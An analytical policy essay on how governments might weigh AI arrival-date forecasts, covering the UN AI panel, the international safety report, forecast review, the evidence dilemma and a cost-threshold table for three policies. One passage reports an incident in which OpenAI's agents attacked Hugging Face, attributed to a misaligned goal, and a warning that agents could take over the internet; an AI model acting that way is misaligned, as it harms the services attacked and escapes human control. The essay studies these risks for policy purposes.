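The new bodies are clearly faster than the IPCC. The UN panel wrote its whole report in less time than the IPCC normally allows for the first expert review of a draft. The haste led to errors, such as the summary's claim that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The body of the report gives a figure of roughly 60%, compared with 1940, and only for the United States.

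Without line-by-line approval, no diplomat could delete a finding on the speed of AI, as delegates in Berlin deleted figures on emissions in 2014, but no minister has agreed to the findings either. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that a scientific panel loses authority if it neglects either political legitimacy or scientific credibility. The UN panel gets some legitimacy from the Assembly's vote to appoint its members, but less with the United States, which voted against them.

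More government involvement would not fill the first three rows of the table. Government approval can make an estimate harder to disown, but experts have to produce the estimate first, and neither body has estimated when any AI capability will arrive.

### Evidence from websites

Much of the evidence on the pace of AI has never been through a journal. The reference list for the safety report's chapter on 2030 only partly supports the objection that both bodies lend official authority to unreviewed preprints when they pass them on to governments. Of the 89 works it adds, 16 appear as preprints, and several of those have since passed review at a conference. METR's paper has also passed review, and the UN panel cites it from the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

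The chapter depends more heavily on websites and on one organisation, Epoch AI, which is the source of 17 of the 89 works. Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho was one of the report's writers. Both halves of the UN panel's chart on the pace of progress also come from an Epoch AI page. Epoch's data may be the best available, but a mistake in them would reach governments through both bodies.

*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism about independence from the companies. It points out that the panel warns about developers assessing their own products and then relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them. It gives METR's doubling time as an example, but METR is a nonprofit that sells no AI models, though it needs the companies' cooperation for some of its work. The panel's figure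 that AI developers "reportedly" use AI to write 75% of their new code is a better example, because outsiders can rarely check such a number. The panel uses it to introduce the idea of a feedback loop in AI progress.

Both bodies justify moving quickly by citing what they call the evidence dilemma, in which governments that wait for conclusive evidence may get it too late to act. The doubling time supports their argument, because METR's reviewed paper contains the older, slower figure and the faster ones appeared on websites. A panel restricted to reviewed work would have given ministers an outdated figure. But the panel should still check what it borrows. titotal, working alone and unpaid, fitted new curves to METR's data, and the panel's 40 experts could have arranged a similar check.

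Bengio and colleagues at least mark sources from AI companies with an asterisk, so readers can see where a claim depends on a company's word. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to be similarly open about itself. The panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not say how much each gave, and it has published no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues also consider it unclear whether states can filter what the panel publishes. The panel says it had full discretion, which partly answers this, but its statement does not explain how members settled their disagreements.

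The same critics object that the panel smoothed over disagreements it has a mandate to document. Their objection is strong when it comes to the pace of AI. The panel's economists and engineers could hardly all have agreed on whether the doubling will continue, and a minister would have learned more from a sentence on how far apart they were than from the agreed text.

### What governments have done with the findings

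Both bodies avoid policy recommendations. Bengio told reporters in July that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Governments therefore have to draw their own conclusions from the findings on the pace of AI progress, and most of officials' public comments on those findings are very general.

The ministers' forewords to the 2026 safety report are a mild case of first-degree uptake. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote that the pace of progress required an up-to-date shared understanding of what AI can do. His Indian counterpart, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put more emphasis on fair access to computing power and data. Neither mentioned a doubling time or any of the four scenarios. A foreword is weak evidence of influence, because a minister who agrees to write one usually already supports the report.

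António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, used the preliminary report more directly. At its launch he told governments not to wait, because the further AI advances without shared rules, the less say they will have over the result. He cited no forecast or rate of progress, and his argument is compatible with expecting human-level AI in 2045.

The UN timed the report for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres told the panel in March that its report would be a reference point for the meeting, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. Governments received the report five days before the meeting and had only that time to ask their own experts what "four to seven months" meant. IPCC delegates, by contrast, have already commented on drafts when they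 arrive at an approval session. Sending the report to every government does not mean that they used it.

The panel can also issue thematic briefs between its annual reports. It released the first on 21 September 2026, about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief's main finding, that the attack combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Nine days earlier, Amodei had cited the same incident in support of his warning that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The panel separated what the incident showed from what might follow. It did not predict a severe loss of control, so officials who wanted a date still had only Amodei's. The panel added that this uncertainty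 was not evidence that people would keep control.

The panel has suggested child safety, the environment and financial markets, among other subjects, for later briefs. It has not suggested the pace of AI progress, but it has left the list open. If the panel took ten weeks again, a brief on the AI Futures Project's November forecast would come out in January 2027, at the start of the year in which the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher.

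## Whether policy should wait for an assessment

A government that wants an assessed date for the arrival of advanced AI still has to wait for one. The case for waiting has four premises:

1. Forecasts that guide policy should survive review by people other than their authors.
2. AI timeline models have not survived such a review.
3. A body like the IPCC could supply it.
4. Waiting for that body costs less than acting on a wrong forecast.

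Someone who accepts only the first three has a reason to commission an assessment, but no reason to put off other decisions until it is ready. The case for delay depends on how much harm waiting would do, which varies widely between policies.

### Why officials should want outside review

Governments have to justify restrictions to the people who bear them, and a probability that nobody can explain is a poor justification. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) applies this principle to estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to similar past events, as car insurers do, or by deducing it from a reliable theory, as scientists partly do for asteroid impacts. A forecaster who can do neither can ask to be trusted because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that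 none of this works for extinction by AI, because nothing like it has happened, no theory covers it, and a good record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting rare events.

They support the point about records with a calculation. Suppose one forecaster gives the true probability every time, and another does too, except that she never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only 1% of questions, and their scores barely differ even there. With a floor of ε, the average gap between their logarithmic scores is on the order of ε², while the random noise in an average over N questions shrinks as 1/√N. Telling them apart therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ questions, or a hundred million for a 1% floor. With the Brier score, which averages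 squared errors, it takes about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

Forecasts of arrival dates are easier to check than forecasts of rare events. A median of mid-2028 will look right or wrong within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones for this reason, though they complain about the definitions. In 2024, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The two researchers agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. They were harsher about estimates that start from the computation done by the human brain, as most of Cotra's anchors do, and called the assumptions far more tenuous than those in asteroid models.

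They also want stronger justification for policies that cost more or burden some people much more than others. A workshop of 22 experts on AI risk models came to a similar view. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says that a model may be good enough for ranking precautions but inadequate for setting a legal threshold. The workshop dealt with models of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, not timelines, but the same distinction applies to timelines. It is reasonable to require outside review of a forecast that would justify banning a product, but not before a committee holds a hearing like the one at which Hansen testified in 1988.

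### Whether open criticism is review enough

Defenders of forecasting argue that published probabilities make forecasters accountable because anyone can check the probabilities against what happens. Redwood Research's post on Anthropic's early-2027 date for powerful AI is a good example, and is more useful to an official than a general complaint about hype. It replaced the company's loose description of powerful AI with a more precise one that events could confirm or refute, and put the chance of such AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

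However, judging forecasters by arrival dates is slow. Suppose an official trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives the automated coder a 50% chance of arriving by mid-2028 while the other gives it 10%. If it arrives by then, the official should favour the first forecaster by five to one. If it doesn't, the official should favour the second by only 1.8 to one (0.9/0.5), because the first also gave a 50% chance that it wouldn't arrive by then. Smaller predictions that fall due every few months provide more evidence, but skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores may not carry over to predicting takeoff.

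Forecasters and their critics also borrow from one another. METR's model forecasts near-full automation of AI research around 2032. The *February 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR describes this model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's, so it is not an independent second opinion. If both models have the same flaw, their agreement will hide it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn of a similar effect in forecasting tournaments, where published medians can anchor the next round's estimates and narrow their range although nobody has learned anything new.

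Some of the reasoning behind a date can't be criticized. One of Kokotajlo's colleagues at the AI Futures Project guessed that, outside the model's explicit parameters, the biggest difference between their dates for the automated coder was "pure vibes-level". Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents pointed to 2027 or maybe 2028, and the colleague felt it would take longer. The colleague was frank about this, but a referee can't check either feeling. Such feelings also change quickly. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update gave a median of early 2031 for the full automation of AI research and placed it between Kokotajlo's view and Lifland's, then decided after looking more closely that this didn't accurately describe their own views.

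The claim that timeline models have not survived outside review is about half right. Critics have forced many corrections, but no appointed body has compared the corrected models with rival models.

### What an IPCC for AI would have to work with

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), modelled on the IPCC and on similar panels for biodiversity and the ozone layer. Bengio was a co-author, and several others worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The group considered the aim worthwhile but were not sure the commission would succeed. There was little research on the risks of advanced AI, and no mature discipline like climate science to keep the experts independent of the governments that would nominate them. They thought smaller, less official panels might work better if AI moved too fast for such a commission.

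Bommasani would start with researchers instead of governments. He wants NeurIPS, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, to try three inexpensive experiments: a year-round working group, a track for papers that survey researchers' views or reconcile conflicting evidence, and debates with surveys before and after. The surveys would at least show whether the arguments changed anyone's views. In a long forecasting tournament in 2022 that paid participants to persuade one another about existential risks, few changed their minds.

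He suggests starting with consensus on how to choose tests of AI models and how to set legal thresholds, neither of which requires agreement on a date. He admits that the conference depends heavily on money from the AI industry, but thinks it can manage the problem much as it does with its rules for conflicts of interest among reviewers of papers. Those rules keep a reviewer away from a particular paper, which is harder to arrange when the whole organisation has the conflict.

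A panel of either kind would have few independent timeline models to compare. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models and mention Bayesian model averaging, a method from weather forecasting that gives more weight to models with more predictive skill. Applied to arrival dates, it would work like this:

P(arrival by year t) = Σ wₖ × Pₖ(arrival by year t), where wₖ is proportional to πₖ × P(past data | model k).

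Here Pₖ is the forecast of model k, πₖ is the panel's initial trust in that model, and the last factor measures how well the model predicted the data. The weights add up to 1. Since no automated coder has arrived yet, the data can test only what the models imply about earlier progress, such as the growth of time horizons. titotal's two accelerating curves matched that growth almost equally well but diverged widely by 2030. The formula would barely change their weights, so the averaged forecast for 2030 would mostly reflect the panel's initial trust in each curve.

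The workshop participants still saw value in comparing imperfect models, because models that give different estimates of a risk may show that the same precaution would reduce it most. Similarly, two timeline models with medians 20 years apart might both depend mainly on how much AI speeds up research, and a panel could tell governments to measure this speedup without settling on a date.

The lack of past arrivals is harder to overcome. Insurers can check a flood model against records of floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the events that would validate a model of AI catastrophes are the ones it is supposed to help people avoid. The arrival of an automated coder would test a timeline model too late to help a government prepare, even though it would not itself be a catastrophe. The workshop's partial remedies were to test how sensitive a model is to its inputs and to run experiments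 on single parts of it. A panel could do both for a timeline model, for instance by commissioning trials of how much AI speeds up programmers.

Much of the best evidence belongs to companies. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, and a panel without stronger rights of access would have the same difficulty. Jackson and colleagues suggest tiered disclosure, in which the public sees general findings and trusted technical bodies see the details. They also report interest in a neutral go-between like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which grew out of companies' reluctance to give data directly to regulators. Either arrangement would require companies to cooperate, voluntarily or by law.

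The IPCC's own history seems to support the objection about political pressure more than any other. Participants in the workshop said that governments with an interest in low estimates had been able to press the IPCC for them, and that its reports had understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. But the record is mixed, since the IPCC's 1990 projection was too warm. Bommasani cites the narrower criticism that consensus favours expected outcomes and plays down extreme ones, which also applies to the UN panel's search for common ground. A panel could reduce this bias by publishing the spread of its members' estimates instead of a single agreed range.

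A body like the IPCC could expose errors in AI timeline forecasts and publish a range of dates, but it could not yet give ministers the kind of confidence the IPCC has in its warming projections.

### The evidence dilemma

In the evidence dilemma that Bengio's teams describe, waiting carries risks, but acting early may bring ineffective or unnecessary rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that some rules supply the missing knowledge. If they are right, governments do not always have to choose between acting early and learning more. The paper distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process.

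They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to require the label. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models with the government, commissioning independent risk assessments, reporting the use of computing power, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. Most of this information would also help a panel trying to assess timelines, so a government that refused to require any disclosure until the panel had finished would deprive the panel of that evidence.

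Casper and colleagues also distrust calls for more evidence because tobacco and fossil fuel companies made similar calls for years, insisting that the science was too uncertain to justify action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later broke with the company, called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". A clean safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986.

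The comparison with tobacco fits predictions of when powerful AI will arrive less well than it fits harms from AI. Cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous, whereas AI companies have made some of the earliest predictions for powerful AI, and Anthropic used one to argue for more electricity and tighter export controls. An official who asks Anthropic for the evidence behind its date is not helping the industry delay regulation.

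One of the paper's targets was a 2024 essay in which Bommasani and 16 co-authors called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues criticized its proposals as unworkably vague and pointed out that five of the 17 had company ties that the essay did not disclose. Bommasani and a larger group returned to the subject in *Science* in July 2025, this time listing their company ties. They warned that industries had used demands for evidence to justify inaction, and they urged governments to encourage testing before release, make companies publish more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers from legal action. These recommendations are close to Casper's position, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much evidence a costly restriction needs.

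The *Science* article also recommends if-then rules, which specify in advance what a government will do if a certain kind of evidence appears. People who disagree about when AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job can still agree on what to do once a test shows that it can. Such a rule contains no date, but somebody has to build the test before it is needed.

Process rules also have drawbacks. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible compared with the risks from AI. That is probably fair for a company with billions in revenue, but Jackson and colleagues note that publishing too much detail about a dangerous scenario could help someone carry it out. A disclosure rule therefore has to specify who can see which details.

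Narayanan and Kapoor are much more sceptical about forecasts but make a partly similar recommendation. They want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. A reader replied that because the risk is uncertain, policies should also do some good if it turns out to be high. The reader has a point, because weak evidence for a high estimate is not evidence for a low one. Waiting for an assessment also involves a forecast. A ministry that leaves its ten-year plan unchanged until the assessment comes out is assuming that nothing will make the plan obsolete in the meantime.

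The risk of waiting depends on how long the assessment takes. If a panel chose its authors in January 2027 and took as long as the IPCC's physical science group did for its 2021 report, it would finish in mid-2030. If it worked as fast as the UN panel, it could finish in 2027, but it would have less time to rebuild any forecaster's model.

### Two forecasts and three decisions

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028. The AI Futures Project now describes this milestone as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Outsiders can't directly observe which option a company would prefer, so they might disagree about whether the milestone had arrived.

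The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026 about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both years are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median chance that most of the panel would agree it had done so was 80%. Multiplying 80% by one half gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the unconditional even-odds date is later than 2050. (This is only approximate, because it combines the medians of two separate answers.)

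The 22-year gap between the mid-2028 and 2050 forecasts comes partly from their different definitions. A company could stop needing programmers long before AI surpassed the best lawyers and managers, so both forecasts could turn out to be right. But the forecasters also disagree, since in January 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI, on a slightly different definition, was December 2030. Averaging the two dates would give 2039, which doesn't correspond to any defined milestone. Both forecasts are also open to dispute. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates earlier since April, and the institute's experts have already greatly underestimated progress on at least one mathematics benchmark.

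Suppose a government is considering three policies that would start in January 2027.

A **one-year disclosure rule** would make AI companies report their test results, serious incidents and how much AI is speeding up their research. It would expire six months before Kokotajlo's median and more than two decades before the panel's. The government should adopt it whichever forecast it accepts, because the rule costs little, the legislature can let it lapse, and the reports would help show which forecast was more accurate. An official who expected an automated coder in 2028 would adopt the same rule but want the first reports by spring.

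A three-year testing programme would be half finished at Kokotajlo's median date. If he is right, the government needs tests for automated AI research and loss of control by the end of 2027, and a report in December 2029 would come 18 months too late. If the panel is right, the testers could spend their first two years developing better methods. Both forecasts support funding the programme, but they imply a different order of work. The government could do the urgent tests first without deciding which forecast is right, at the risk of having to redo some of them. Jackson and colleagues report general agreement at the workshop that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model, should trigger updates to risk models, a practice that would also suit the testing programme.

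A ten-year plan for power stations and transmission lines would run until the end of 2036. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the automated coder would arrive less than two years into the plan. Demand for computing power could then rise sharply, and a government that had built for steady growth would run short of electricity. On the panel's forecast, AGI would probably arrive long after the plan ended, and a government that had built for a surge might leave its citizens paying for idle power stations. The choice of forecast could change how much a government should build, and construction is hard to reverse.

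A doctoral researcher whom Marcus quoted in his newsletter recommends starting from the decision, because a probability of disaster matters only for the choices that depend on it. The same approach works for arrival dates. Let p be the chance that advanced AI arrives early enough for a policy to matter, L the net benefit of having acted if it does, and C the cost wasted if it doesn't. Acting is worthwhile if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or when p exceeds C / (C + L). The table uses invented costs and benefits to compare an official who shares Kokotajlo's expectations and puts p at 60% with one who is closer to the panel and puts it at 15%.

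| Policy | Wasted cost (C) | Net benefit (L) | Act if p exceeds | Official at 60% | Official at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | 1 | 49 | 2% | Acts | Acts |
| Testing programme | 10 | 90 | 10% | Acts | Acts |
| Infrastructure plan | 100 | 150 | 40% | Acts | Waits |

With these numbers, an assessment could change only the infrastructure decision, where the two officials' estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A disclosure rule would meet its threshold even if the true chance were 3%. The result depends on the costs as well as the dates, so a much more expensive testing programme would also need an assessed date. A long ban on training more capable models probably would too, because it would be very costly if the danger were decades away.

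Even for the infrastructure plan, the government could secure sites, permits and grid connections in 2027 and delay only the largest construction contracts until a panel had finished. The panel would also have to estimate electricity demand, since neither forecast does. An automated coder might reduce demand by finding ways to run AI on less power, or increase it by making computing so valuable that companies bought far more. The energy ministry needs to know how likely demand is to outgrow the existing plan before new power stations could open, and a panel could estimate that without agreeing on the year AGI will arrive.
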